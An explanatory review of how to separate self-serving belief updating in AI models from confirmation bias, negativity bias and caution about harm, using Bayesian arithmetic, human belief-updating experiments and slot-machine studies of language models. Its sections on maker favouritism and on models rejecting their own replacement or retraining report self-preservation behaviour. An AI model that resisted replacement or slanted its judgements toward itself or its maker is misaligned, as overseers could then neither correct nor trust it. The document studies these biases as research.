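# Confirmation bias, negativity bias and caution about harm as look-alikes of self-serving updating in AI systems

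## Self-serving updating and three errors that resemble it

Self-serving updating is a tendency to give more weight to evidence that favours oneself than to equally strong evidence that does not. Economists and psychologists have looked for it in people for years, often by giving them news about their own intelligence, looks or prospects. Whether it occurs in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now matters too, because people ask these models to judge questions that concern the models themselves. They may ask whether a model is reliable, how its maker compares with a competitor, or whether a company should retrain it or replace it with a newer one.

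Some models answer differently when their maker is involved. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts in which a user mentions a possible investment in an AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its maker, than when it was OpenAI.

That comparison changes only one name, but most evidence is less controlled. A model that underweights a report of its own faults may be favouring itself, or it may underweight any report that contradicts its current view. Confirmation bias, negativity bias and excessive caution about harm can all produce results that look self-serving, though none of them involves the model's own interest.

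### Bayes' rule in odds form

Belief updating means changing a stated probability after receiving evidence. A model's "belief" here means only the probability or judgement it expresses. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) use "belief" the same way for a model's estimates of medical risk, "without implying human-like mental states".

The prior is the probability someone assigns to a claim before seeing the evidence. How far it should move depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For example, a computer might draw balls from one of two urns, the first holding five blue balls and three red, the second three blue and five red. The probability of drawing a blue ball is 5/8 from the first urn and 3/8 from the second, so a blue ball supports the first urn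 with a likelihood ratio of 5 to 3. *Belief updating*, an experiment by the economist Kai Barron with 222 people in London and Berlin, used these urns. Researchers in this field often use urns because they leave no doubt about how strong the evidence is.

Bayes' rule is simplest in odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1−*p*), so 80% is 4 to 1 and 20% is 1 to 4. The rule is then

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

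If the odds in favor of a claim are 4 to 1, supporting evidence with a strength of 3 to 1 triples them to 12 to 1, a probability of 92.3%. Opposing evidence of the same strength divides the original odds by three, giving 4 to 3, or 57.1%.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}} = \log\frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}} + \log(\text{likelihood ratio}).$$

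On this scale, called log odds, evidence of equal strength moves every belief by the same amount. On the percentage scale, the amount also depends on headroom, the room a probability has to move before it reaches 0 or 100%. The judge who went from 80% to 92.3% moved 12.3 points, and the judge who went from 80% to 57.1% moved 22.9, although neither made a mistake. A study that compared raw percentage points would therefore find a bias towards bad news in a perfect reasoner.

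Evidence weight is the observed shift in log odds divided by the shift that Bayes' rule prescribes. A weight of 1 means the shift was correct, 2 means it was twice as large as it should have been, and 0 means the evidence had no effect. If a judge starts at 80%, meets opposing evidence of 3 to 1 and stops at 69.8%, the log odds have moved by half of the prescribed log 3, so the weight is 0.5.

Barron's experiment uses a version of the rule, taken from earlier work by Möbius and colleagues, that gives good and bad news separate weights. After good news the equation is

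$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{after}}) = \delta\,\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{before}}) + \gamma_{\text{good}}\log(\text{LR}),$$

where "logit" is another name for log odds and LR is the strength of the evidence. After bad news the last term is subtracted and has its own multiplier, γ<sub>bad</sub>. A judge who follows Bayes' rule has all three multipliers equal to 1. If γ<sub>good</sub> is larger than γ<sub>bad</sub>, the judge responds more to welcome news. The multiplier δ does a different job: above 1 it exaggerates whatever the judge already thought, and below 1 it pulls the judge back towards 50%.

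### Measuring the weight in a language model

Outside the urn task, there is no given likelihood ratio to check a model's updates against. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) used outcomes instead. They showed models a series of published biology results and, after each one, asked for the probability of a related hypothesis, such as that a certain drug raises the activity of a certain gene. They then compared the size of the log-odds shifts with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. Every model updated too much, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The worst was Qwen3, an open model, whose updates were about eight times larger than the outcomes justified when it answered without reasoning first.

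These models had no stake in the biology, so an evidence weight far from 1 is not a sign of self-interest. A difference between weights could be, which is why a test needs a neutral control, meaning the same updating task with content in which the judge has no stake.

The weights given to each result may not even be stable enough to add up. A supporting and an opposing result shown together should shift the log odds by the sum of their separate shifts. For the same version of Qwen3, Igoe and colleagues found that the combined shift differed from that sum by 7.54 decibans, a factor of nearly six in the odds.

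Asking the model how strong the evidence is would be simpler, but its answer may be unreliable. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting system that adds up log likelihood ratios as in the equation above, and reports that asking a model for the log ratio in a single call gave inflated values, often with the wrong sign. The system did better when the model scored the two possible answers separately. A model judging itself could also understate the strength of evidence against itself and then update correctly on its own rating. An experimenter who computed the evidence weight from the model's own ratio would then get 1 and miss the bias.

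Equal priors can also call for different updates on the same evidence, because one may rest on more data than the other. If an observer began with no idea of a coin's bias, one head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both justify a prediction of 50% for the next toss. One more head should move the first prediction to 60% but the second only to about 51%. Similarly, an estimate of how often a system makes mistakes should move less if it rests on a long record than on a short one. A model may have encountered far more text about its own maker than about a small competitor, in which case a smaller update about the maker could be correct.

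Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured how firmly nine openly available models held such predictions. They call this firmness "weight" and count it in coin tosses, but it is a different quantity from evidence weight. Sixty-four tosses should have a weight of 64. Their weight was 20 to 53, depending on the model, when they were written out as a sequence, and 9 to 151 when they were summarised as a total. When the models first wrote down the totals in a reasoning step, the weight was 58 to 67 in either format. A fair comparison between a model and its rival therefore needs evidence of the same strength and in the same format.

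### What the weight depends on

A judging model shows a self-serving asymmetry if, all else being equal, the weight it gives evidence depends on whether the conclusion favours the model. Conclusions that favour the model's maker or leave the model unchanged also count as favouring it.

A high opinion of oneself does not meet this definition. A model that starts out 80% confident in its own reliability and 20% confident in a rival's, then gives every piece of evidence a weight of 1, is updating fairly, even though its priors may be unfair. Many measures of favouritism mix priors with updating. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) compares how favourably models respond to controversies about their own maker and about other companies, on a scale from −1 to 1, and puts xAI's models at 0.15. That figure could reflect the models' initial opinions, how they weighed the news stories, or just gentler wording.

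The definition assumes no motive either, since "self-serving" only describes a pattern in how a model weights evidence. The pattern could come from training text that praises one company more than another, or from a prompt that assigns the model a role. The "self" can also be minimal. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models favoured whichever identity they took themselves to have at that moment, and it denies that this implies sentience or a human sense of self. Betley and colleagues refer to a model's "values", but they mostly infer these from behaviour and warn that the inference can be wrong.

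In confirmation bias the weight depends on agreement with the prior. Evidence that fits the current view gets more than evidence that contradicts it, whatever the subject. At a prior of exactly 50% no evidence agrees or disagrees, so the error has nothing to act on. (A close relative, choice-supportive bias, needs no new evidence at all: confidence in an answer grows because the judge has already given it.)

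The term "confirmation bias" also has an older use, for how people search for evidence. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had eleven models guess the hidden rule behind three numbers by proposing further triples and learning whether each one fitted. The models tended to propose triples that matched their current guess, and those that did so most found the rule least often. Proposing matching triples is not always a mistake, since one can still refute the guess when the true rule is narrower. This form of bias affects which evidence a model collects. A model gathering evidence about itself could reach a flattering answer through one-sided search even if it weighed every item correctly, so an experiment on how models weigh evidence has to supply the evidence.

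A judge with negativity bias gives bad news more weight than good news, regardless of whom the news concerns or what the judge believed before.

Harm-caution is a tendency to overweight signs of danger, or to act on them even when harm is unlikely. Much bad news involves no danger, such as a poor score on a history quiz. Some alarming news is also good news by another measure. For example, a test result showing that a new model is unusually skilled at breaking into computers is a success for its engineers. Safety training may well strengthen harm-caution, because it teaches models to treat possible harm as serious, but this hypothesis should be tested.

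Acting on a low probability of danger is not necessarily an updating error. A judge who considers one missed danger as bad as many false alarms can correctly estimate a 10% chance of danger and still raise the alarm. Someone who sees only the alarm cannot tell this judge from one who wrongly believes the danger is likely.

### One judge at 80% and at 20%

In an invented case, a model puts 80% on the claim "this system is reliable" and receives evidence of strength 3 to 1. Its only bias is confirmation bias. It gives full weight to evidence that agrees with its prior and half weight to evidence that contradicts it.

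| Prior | Evidence on reliability | Bayes' rule | Judge with confirmation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | supporting | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| 80% | opposing | 57.1% | 69.8% |
| 20% | supporting | 42.9% | 30.2% |
| 20% | opposing | 7.7% | 7.7% |

If "this system" is the model itself, the first two rows look like self-serving updating. The judge gives praise full weight and criticism half weight, and it ends up 12.7 points too confident in its own reliability. In the last two rows, the only change to the judge is that it starts from 20%. It then gives criticism full weight and resists praise, so an observer might call it self-critical or wonder whether its developers had trained it to be modest.

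A flattering prior and a self-interested conclusion usually come together. If a model starts out thinking well of itself, evidence in its favour also agrees with its prior, so no amount of data collected at a prior of 80% can distinguish self-serving updating from confirmation bias. Varying the prior removes the ambiguity.

Confirmation bias can also look like self-serving updating in studies of people. *Belief updating* considers whether an apparent preference for good news might really be a bias towards the prior, and finds that the evidence weighs against this as a general explanation. Of three economic studies that found stronger responses to good news, one also found bias towards the prior. The other two, by Eil and Rao and by Möbius and colleagues, did not. Researchers therefore need to rule out confirmation bias in each case, but they shouldn't presume it.

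### Whose bad news it is

A judge with negativity bias lowers its opinion of a system too far when it reads a report of that system's failures. If the report is about its own maker's system, the judge looks self-critical. If an equally strong report is about a rival's system, the judge's own maker looks better by comparison, and the judge seems to favour its own side.

Negativity bias can also help the company when the model judges one of the company's critics. Suppose a journalist has accused the company of carelessness, and the model has to say how far to trust the accusation. A model with negativity bias gives too much weight to evidence that the journalist got an earlier story wrong and, by comparison, too little to evidence that earlier stories held up. It therefore trusts the accusation too little, which helps the company. Such a model would appear to favour the company throughout if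 it were tested only on rivals and critics, and to do the reverse if it were tested only on its own failures.

Pooling all the items is a poor remedy because the average depends on how many items the experimenter chose to include about the model and how many about its competitors.

### Caution that looks like self-preservation

Caution about harm is hardest to distinguish from self-serving updating when the alarming evidence concerns a change to the model. Suppose an operator asks a deployed model whether to retrain it, and the evidence includes a warning that retraining might weaken a safeguard. A model that overweights danger will advise against retraining, and so will one that gives extra weight to reasons for staying as it is. Both can cite the same warning in the same words. The advice may also be right, if the safeguard is at risk.

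Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) found a way to reduce this ambiguity in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They gave 23 models a choice between keeping a deployed system and installing a candidate that scored better on average, by at most five percentage points. Each model met each scenario twice, once as the deployed system and once as the candidate, with identical scores. Many models rejected the upgrade when they were the deployed system, citing "operational risks", switching costs or proven reliability, but dismissed such costs when they were the candidate. Thirteen of the 23 reversed their choice to favour their own role in more than 40% of scenarios. The rate of such reversals ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast that does not reason before answering.

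If the experiment had used only the deployed role, any refusal could have reflected either caution or self-preservation. But each model was also cast as the candidate, and a judge who is simply wary of replacing working systems should be wary in both roles. Migliarini and colleagues do not count refusals in both roles as self-preservation. Caution alone therefore cannot explain decisions that reversed when the role changed. Obedience to the prompt might explain some of these reversals, since a model cast as the candidate may think its job is to argue for the candidate. The models gave decisions but no probabilities, so the result does not show whether a model misjudged the risk or applied a different threshold to it. Reversals were most common when the candidate's advantage was under two points, where a reasonable person could go either way.

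Caution about harm can also make a model look selfless. If a deployed model is judging evidence that it has been leaking customers' data, strong caution will make it quick to recommend its own removal, but the recommendation will again reflect caution about harm rather than how the model weighs its own interests.

### When the errors hide a real asymmetry

Now suppose the judge does have a self-serving asymmetry and gives half weight to any evidence against itself. Suppose it also has negativity bias and gives half weight to good news of every kind. When the subject is its own reliability, negativity bias halves the weight of good news and the self-serving asymmetry halves the weight of bad news. Because the two weights are equal, an experimenter would conclude that the judge updates slowly but does not favor itself.

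Confirmation bias can also hide self-serving updating when the prior is low and exaggerate it when the prior is high. Suppose the self-serving judge starts with a 20% prior that it is reliable and also halves the weight of any evidence that contradicts its prior. Confirmation bias then halves the weight of supporting evidence, and self-serving updating halves the weight of opposing evidence, so both get a weight of 0.5. Supporting evidence moves the judge to 30.2% and opposing evidence moves it to 12.6%. At a prior of 80%, both errors reduce the weight of opposing evidence. If their effects multiply, that weight drops to a quarter and the judge falls only to 75.2%, whereas Bayes' rule gives 57.1%.

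Caution about harm can hide self-serving updating even more completely. If the evidence against the model is also a sign of danger, a judge that doubles the weight of danger signals and halves the weight of evidence against itself arrives at exactly 57.1%, the correct answer. A test that used only this kind of evidence would pass it. When the judge reads an equally alarming report about a competitor, it still doubles the weight of the danger signal but no longer discounts the evidence, so its estimate falls from 80% to 30.8%. A crossed design allows such comparisons by varying the subject of the evidence, the prior and the kind of news separately.

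## Human experiments on good and bad news

Most methods for telling self-interest apart from other sources of error come from experiments on people. Around 2011, psychologists and economists reported that people learn more from good news about themselves than from bad news. Other researchers then ran similar experiments on matters in which participants had no stake, such as dice rolls, and some found that people weighed evidence unequally there too.

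### The life-events task

Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, asked 19 people how likely they were to experience each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each answer, the participant saw how likely the misfortune was for an average person in similar circumstances. In a second session, they estimated all 80 risks again.

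The same statistic can be good or bad news, depending on what the person expected. Learning that the average risk of cancer is 30% is good news for someone who put their own risk at 40%, but bad news for someone who put it at 10%. In the paper's illustration, the first person lowers their estimate from 40% to 31%, while the second raises theirs only from 10% to 14%.

Fifteen of the 19 participants changed their estimates more after good news. Sharot and colleagues also measured how strongly the size of a person's error predicted the size of the change. A slope of 1 would mean one extra point of change for every extra point of error. The average slope was 0.72 for good news and 0.33 for bad news, and all 19 participants had a steeper slope for good news. Participants remembered both kinds of statistic equally well, so forgetting did not explain the difference. The difference also remained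 after the researchers controlled for how common each misfortune was.

A slope of 1 is not necessarily correct, though. For example, a person with no car should not adopt the average risk of car theft. The slopes therefore do not measure how much weight people gave the evidence.

### Beliefs about one's own intelligence and looks

Economists preferred to use evidence of known strength. Möbius and colleagues asked people how likely they were to have scored in the top half on an intelligence test, in an experiment that Coutts (2018) summarises in *Good news and bad news are still news*. The participants then received hints that were correct three times in four, a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1. They changed their estimates too little after every hint, and they gave good news more weight than bad. Both errors shrank when some of the same people later did the updating task on behalf of a robot.

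Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, gave people feedback on their intelligence and beauty. After good news, participants updated their beliefs fairly close to Bayes' rule. After bad news, they paid less attention to the strength of the evidence, updated less predictably, and became averse to learning more. In a neutral version of the task, the direction of the news made no difference. However, *Belief updating* notes that Eil and Rao found the asymmetry for beauty but not for intelligence.

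The robot and the neutral task are early examples of a control that every such study now needs, in which people have nothing to gain from either answer. Economists had run urn experiments for decades, but as Coutts points out, they had little reason to ask whether people gave more weight to a signal that an event had happened than to a signal that it had not. As a result, nobody knew how evenly people weighed the two kinds of signal when they had no stake in the outcome.

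### Three contexts in one experiment

Coutts set out to measure this with 326 people at New York University. Each participant judged the probability of four events:

- Two rolled dice had shown nothing but two named numbers (a chance of about 11%).
- Exactly two of four rolled dice had shown a named number (about 12%).
- The participant had guessed New York's average temperature on a random past day to within five degrees Fahrenheit.
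- The participant had scored in the top 15% on a quiz of maths and English.

After giving a first estimate, the participant received three hints about whether the event had happened. The instructions described three gremlins who knew the answer, two who always told the truth and one who always lied. For each hint, a randomly chosen gremlin said that the event had or had not happened, so a hint was right two times in three and had a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1. The participant stated a new probability after each hint.

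Coutts varied what people had to gain. For each event, participants drew a token from a bag, and half of the tokens gave them a chance at an extra $80 if the event had happened. Independently of this, about 30% of the participants judged the quiz score of an anonymous partner in the room instead of their own. Coutts classed an event as having a stake if the $80 was attached to it or if it concerned the participant's own quiz score, and as neutral otherwise. Participants could earn money for accurate probabilities in every condition, including the neutral ones.

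The analysis used the same equation as Barron's, with separate weights for "yes" hints (the event happened) and "no" hints. When a participant has a stake, "yes" is good news and "no" is bad news. A good-news effect therefore requires more than a larger weight on "yes". The gap between the two weights has to be more favourable to "yes" when there is a stake than when there is none:

$$(\beta_{\text{yes}}-\beta_{\text{no}})_{\text{stake}} > (\beta_{\text{yes}}-\beta_{\text{no}})_{\text{neutral}}.$$

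In the estimated weights below, the rows for single events combine participants with and without the $80.

| What people judged | Weight on "yes" | Weight on "no" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events with a stake | 0.594 | 0.782 | −0.189 |
| All neutral events | 0.576 | 0.812 | −0.236 |
| Own quiz score | 0.590 | 0.834 | −0.244 |
| Partner's quiz score | 0.709 | 0.732 | −0.023 |
| Temperature guess | 0.684 | 0.818 | −0.133 |
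| Two dice | 0.476 | 0.821 | −0.345 |
| Four dice | 0.404 | 0.886 | −0.482 |

People gave "no" more weight than "yes", the opposite of a good-news effect, whether or not they had a stake. The gap between the two weights with a stake differed from the gap without one by only 0.047, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.55). But the 95% confidence interval for that difference is roughly −0.1 to 0.2, so a good-news effect of up to about 0.2 could have gone undetected, which would not be trivial compared with weights of 0.6 to 0.8.

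The quiz rows show how a reasonable-looking control can mislead. If Coutts had compared only people's own scores with their partners' scores, the results would have suggested that people dwell on bad news about themselves. But the gap was even larger for dice rolls, which aren't personal. One problem with using the partner as a control is that people started with higher estimates for themselves than for others, and updating may depend on the starting estimate.

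### The order and mix of the hints

After seeing these results, Coutts looked for another explanation and found that participants gave less weight to whichever hint they had received less often. Most of the events were unlikely, so 63% of all hints were "no". In the last round, participants who had received one "yes" and two "no" hints overall gave "yes" a weight of 0.305 and "no" a weight of 0.967. Among those who had received two "yes" hints and one "no", the weights were 0.863 for "yes" and 0.557 for "no".

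The order of earlier hints also mattered, although it is irrelevant under Bayes' rule. Among participants who had seen one hint of each kind before the last round, those who saw "no" first gave "no" more weight than "yes" in that round (1.105 against 0.788), while those who saw "yes" first gave the two almost equal weight.

Coutts calls this a new type of confirmation bias, because people favour evidence that agrees with earlier evidence rather than with the prior. It would easily look like a self-serving or self-critical bias in an experiment where one kind of news was more common. Coutts did not plan this analysis in advance, so the effect is better treated as a strong lead than as established.

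The participants' average probability after a hint was 33.8%, still close to the 32.5% given by Bayes' rule. Participants treated their priors as closer to 50% than they were, which raised their mostly low estimates and offset the extra weight on "no", so the asymmetry would not have been visible from the averages alone.

### When the stake is only money

Barron's urn experiment tested the effect of financial stakes with tighter controls. Some participants received £10 if the ball came from one urn and 10p if it came from the other, while a comparison group received 10p either way. Barron also gave participants their priors, which ranged from one in six to five in six, so people with and without a stake could start from the same prior and see the same evidence.

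*Belief updating* found no significant difference between the weights on good and bad news in any group, and the average weights were close to 1. Barron also checked the result without assuming any equation, by comparing people who had the same prior and had seen one equally informative ball. None of the 45 comparisons was significant at the 5% level, although chance alone would usually produce one or two. Most people's individual weights for good and bad news were also similar, which suggests that the average result does not come from optimists and pessimists cancelling each other out.

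Having a stake in the outcome can distort the beliefs people report. A cautious person who stands to win £10 if the blue urn is correct may report a lower probability of blue than they believe, because the accuracy payment then insures them against missing out on the £10. This could hide a good-news effect. Barron measured how much each person misreported known probabilities under the same payments, and corrected for it. Coutts avoided the problem by paying either the $80 or the reward for accuracy, but never both. Neither study found a good-news effect.

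Both results are good evidence that a modest sum of money does not make people update optimistically. They are weaker evidence about the effect of pride, because people may well process evidence about their own abilities differently from evidence about an urn. Barron offers this difference as one possible reason for the conflicting results.

### The statistical objection to the life-events task

Psychologists had meanwhile repeated the life-events task many times, usually with the same result. Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argued that the result was an artefact of the method. As they explained to Neuroskeptic (2016), in *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?*, a fall from 45% to 30% cuts a risk by a third and a rise from 15% to 30% doubles it, but the task treats both as errors of 15 points.

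The problem appears once people have reasons to think their own risk differs from the average. Suppose a perfect reasoner believes that their odds of some illness are half the average person's because they live healthily. They think the average risk is 45%, so they put their own at 29.0%. When they learn that the average is 30%, they still put their odds at half the average, which lowers their own risk to 17.6%. If they had thought the average was 15%, they would have started at 8.1% and moved up to the same 17.6%.

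| Own odds compared with average | Expected 45%, learns 30% | Expected 15%, learns 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Half | falls 11.4 points | rises 9.5 points |
| Double | falls 15.9 points | rises 20.1 points |

In the top row, good news has a larger effect than bad news even though the reasoner has made no mistake. Many participants in these studies put their own risk below the average, so the artefact tends to look like optimism. If the event is pleasant, the same arithmetic produces apparent pessimism, because a lower probability is now the bad news. Shah and colleagues report finding this reversal in their experiments.

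Sharot and colleagues tried to rule out effects of high and low percentages by asking, on half of the trials, for the chance of *not* experiencing the event. This does not remove the artefact, because a reasoner who lowers their estimated risk by 11.4 points raises their estimated chance of avoiding the event by the same amount.

The original task can also mislabel the news. Suppose someone estimates their own risk at 10% and learns that the average is 30%, which the researchers count as bad news. If the person had thought the average was 40%, the news is actually good, and under the same rule their estimate of their own risk should fall to 6.7%. A correct update would then look like a refusal to accept bad news. To avoid this, researchers have to ask people to estimate the average risk as well as their own.

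A related artefact affects studies that ask people how their risk compares with the average person's. According to *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, the rarer the misfortune, the more optimistic unbiased people look in these studies.

Shah and colleagues found no optimism in five experiments that they analysed with several techniques, but they acknowledge that every available technique has important weaknesses. Their case against the original method is stronger than their case for unbiased updating.

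If the asymmetry comes from the arithmetic, it should also appear for neutral events. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Optimism where there is none*, using three pre-registered experiments with 300 people in total. They found seemingly biased updating for neutral events, which a wish for good news cannot explain. The results also varied between samples and methods of analysis in ways the researchers could not interpret.

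### Replies from the other side

Garrett and Sharot (2017), who defend the good-news effect, answered both papers in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*. They reported optimistic updating for pleasant as well as unpleasant events, contrary to the reversal that Shah and colleagues describe. They also found that people stayed closer to Bayes' rule after good news than after bad.

Other data don't fully fit either account. In *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?*, healthy participants moved their estimates for unpleasant events by 12.49 points after good news and 7.98 after bad news. For pleasant events, they moved them by 7.82 points in both directions. General optimism should have produced larger updates after good news for pleasant events too, while the artefact should have produced larger updates after bad news. But the study found no statistically reliable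 difference between the two types of event, so the apparent difference may be noise.

The dispute over neutral events is harder to settle. In *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, Garrett and Sharot (2023) attributed Burton and colleagues' result to changes in the response scale and the range of probabilities. They ran their own version with 100 people, using events such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks. The events' average probabilities ranged from 10% to 70%, and participants could answer from 3% to 77%, which left equal room at both ends. For each person, the analysis included only the events that person had rated as neutral. The size of people's updates did not differ significantly between the two directions (p = 0.74).

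Garrett and Sharot also reanalysed the data from Burton and colleagues, including a fourth experiment, and concluded that the data did not support a bias, but the results are less decisive than that. With all 500 participants pooled, three of the measures gave p-values of 0.06 or 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, while the gap between actual and Bayesian updates did show a bias (p = 0.001). Garrett and Sharot's new experiment is better evidence for their position, although they did not pre-register it. They also analysed only neutral events, so the experiment does not show how much larger the asymmetry would have been for misfortunes in the same people.

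### Comparing updates with Bayesian predictions

A more direct reply is to calculate what each person should have done. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017), in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, asked 27 people for both their own risk and the average risk of 80 misfortunes. They then showed invented averages, which allowed them to assign misfortunes to good or bad news at random and to keep the errors about the same size. The Bayesian prediction keeps the ratio between a person's own odds and the average odds fixed:

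$$\text{own odds after} = \text{true average odds} \times \frac{\text{own odds before}}{\text{believed average odds}}.$$

People changed their estimates by 7.53 points after good news and 6.45 after bad news. Entering the group's average answers into the formula gives updates of about 12.7 points for good news and 13.7 for bad, which suggests that a perfect reasoner would have moved slightly more after bad news. This is only approximate, because the formula should be applied to each answer separately. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux, working trial by trial, found that people departed further from the Bayesian predictions after bad news. A Bayesian model with a bias towards good news fitted the answers better than one without, and a model based on learning rates fitted better still.

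This is probably the strongest evidence for the effect in the life-events task, because it accounts for both the arithmetic and the mislabelled news. But it rests on 27 people and a modest difference (p = 0.024), and the task included no neutral events. Bayesian comparisons have also given mixed results. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* reports widespread conservatism, meaning people generally changed their beliefs less than the evidence justified.

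### What a neutral control can show

Barron counts three economic studies that found stronger responses to good news, three that found stronger responses to bad news, and five, including his own, that found neither. This count can mislead because it includes Coutts's study among those that found stronger responses to bad news, even though the asymmetry in that study was just as large for neutral events.

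Coutts suggests that the mix of positive and negative signals might explain some of the disagreement. A study by Ertac, which found stronger responses to bad news, gave people fewer positive signals than negative ones. If people simply underweight the rarer kind of signal, balanced signals should produce no overall asymmetry. Underweighting therefore does not account for the good-news effects in the studies by Eil and Rao and by Möbius and colleagues, which used signals that were balanced on average.

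An asymmetry that is equally large in the neutral control can be explained without the stake. If it appears only when people have a stake, as Eil and Rao reported, an error that affects every task equally cannot be the cause. Even then, a wish to think well of oneself is only one possible explanation. People know things about themselves that they do not know about an urn, and their initial opinions of themselves may be vaguer, which can change how far the evidence should move them.

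The choice of control also determines what the comparison can show. A partner's quiz score removes the personal stake but keeps the subject matter, while dice remove both. Whether one will buy detergent is neither good nor bad news, but the prediction is still about oneself, so this control cannot show whether people treat evidence about themselves differently from evidence about others. Any control needs the same starting probabilities and the same mix of favourable and unfavourable evidence as the main task. Otherwise the ordinary errors will differ between the two tasks and the comparison will not cancel them.

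Barron could meet these conditions because an experimenter can randomly choose which urn pays £10. A participant's intelligence or beauty can't be assigned this way. Language models are easier to test in this respect because an experimenter can keep the wording of a report the same and change only whether it describes the model itself or a competitor.

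## Slot-machine experiments with language models

*In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) reported an early sign that language models might learn more from good news than from bad. The researchers had Claude-1.2, an early Anthropic model, choose between slot machines, and analysed its choices with methods psychologists had developed for people. The choices looked strongly optimistic, but later work on human learning gives reason to doubt that choices in such games reveal how a player weighs evidence.

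### The casino task

The prompt described four casinos that the model would visit 24 times each. Every casino had two slot machines, and each machine paid either 50 cents or nothing. In one casino both machines paid out 25% of the time, and in another both paid out 75% of the time. In each of the other two, one machine paid out 25% of the time and the other 75%. The prompt did not give these rates. Before each visit it listed the model's earlier choices and their payouts, and the model then named a machine. Schubert and colleagues ran the full set of 96 visits 50 times.

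The model never stated how much it expected a machine to pay, so the researchers inferred this from its choices. They used the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard description of learning by trial and error:

$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - V_{\text{old}}).$$

Here *V* is the payout the learner expects from a machine and *r* is the payout it receives. The difference between them is the prediction error, and the learning rate α is the fraction of that error the learner corrects. At a rate of 0 the learner ignores the outcome, and at 1 it expects the machine to repeat whatever it just did. Another equation turns expectations into choices:

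$$P(\text{choose A}) = \frac{e^{\beta V_A}}{e^{\beta V_A}+e^{\beta V_B}}.$$

The larger β is, the more consistently the learner picks the machine from which it expects more.

To test for optimism, Schubert and colleagues gave the rule two learning rates, one for outcomes better than expected and one for outcomes worse than expected. They searched for the rates that made the model's choices most probable. The rates averaged 0.86 for better-than-expected outcomes and 0.08 for worse-than-expected ones. In an earlier study by Lefebvre and colleagues, people who played a similar game showed a smaller gap in the same direction.

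All seven other models in the study, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and four versions of Llama 2, also had a significantly higher learning rate for good outcomes than for bad ones. Among the Llama models, the gap was about 0.21 larger in the versions trained on human feedback, and it was smaller in the 70-billion-parameter versions than in the 7-billion-parameter ones. Four models from one family are too few to predict how human feedback training or model size would affect the gap in a current system.

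### One update by hand

Suppose the model expects 25 cents from a machine, halfway between the two possible payouts. If the machine pays 50 cents, the prediction error is +25 cents. The expectation rises by 0.86 × 25 = 21.5 cents, to 46.5. If the machine pays nothing, the error is −25 cents, and the expectation falls by only 0.08 × 25 = 2 cents, to 23.

A single win therefore has a lasting effect. Once the expectation has reached 46.5 cents, each loss lowers it by 8%, so it takes eight losses in a row to bring it below 25 cents. If the rate were 0.3 for both wins and losses, one win would raise the expectation to 32.5 cents and one loss would then lower it to 22.8 cents.

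A learner with the fitted rates would also greatly overrate bad machines. For a machine that pays a quarter of the time, the expectation settles around the point where the average upward and downward corrections cancel:

$$0.25 \times 0.86 \times (50 - V) = 0.75 \times 0.08 \times V,$$

which gives *V* ≈ 39 cents. The machine's true average payout is 12.5 cents. If the fitted rates describe how Claude-1.2 updated its expectations, those expectations were far too high. But the rates come only from its choices, and a model could make the same choices for other reasons.

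### The machine not chosen

In another version of the game, the player won or lost a point on each turn, and in half of the casinos also saw what the other machine would have given. Schubert and colleagues fitted four learning rates, one each for good and bad outcomes on the chosen and unchosen machines. The rate was again higher for good outcomes on the chosen machine, but it was higher for bad outcomes on the unchosen one.

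A general preference for good outcomes cannot explain this reversal, because the weight the model gave a win depended on which machine it had picked. The model gave the chosen machine too much credit for winning and the unchosen one too much blame for losing, and both errors favour the choice it had already made. A simpler rule, with one learning rate for outcomes that supported the choice and another for outcomes that went against it, explained the model's choices better than the rule with four rates.

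Like the confirmation bias of the judge who started at 80% or 20%, this kind of learning could be mistaken for loyalty. An AI agent would seem to favour its maker if it happened to start with its maker's software tool, but would seem to favour a rival if it started with the rival's.

### When someone else plays

In some casinos, someone else played on half of the visits, and the model only observed the results. For those visits, the prompt said "someone else played" instead of "you played". The other player used both machines equally often. For the model's own plays, the fitted learning rates were 0.36 for good outcomes and 0.08 for bad ones. For the other player's results, a single rate was enough for both good and bad outcomes. Schubert and colleagues concluded that the asymmetry disappears when the model has no control over the choice.

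The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The researchers compared a rule with one learning rate for the other player's results against a rule with two, using a score that penalises extra parameters. The one-rate rule scored better, with an average posterior probability of 0.78, but because of the penalty it could have done so even if the two rates differed.

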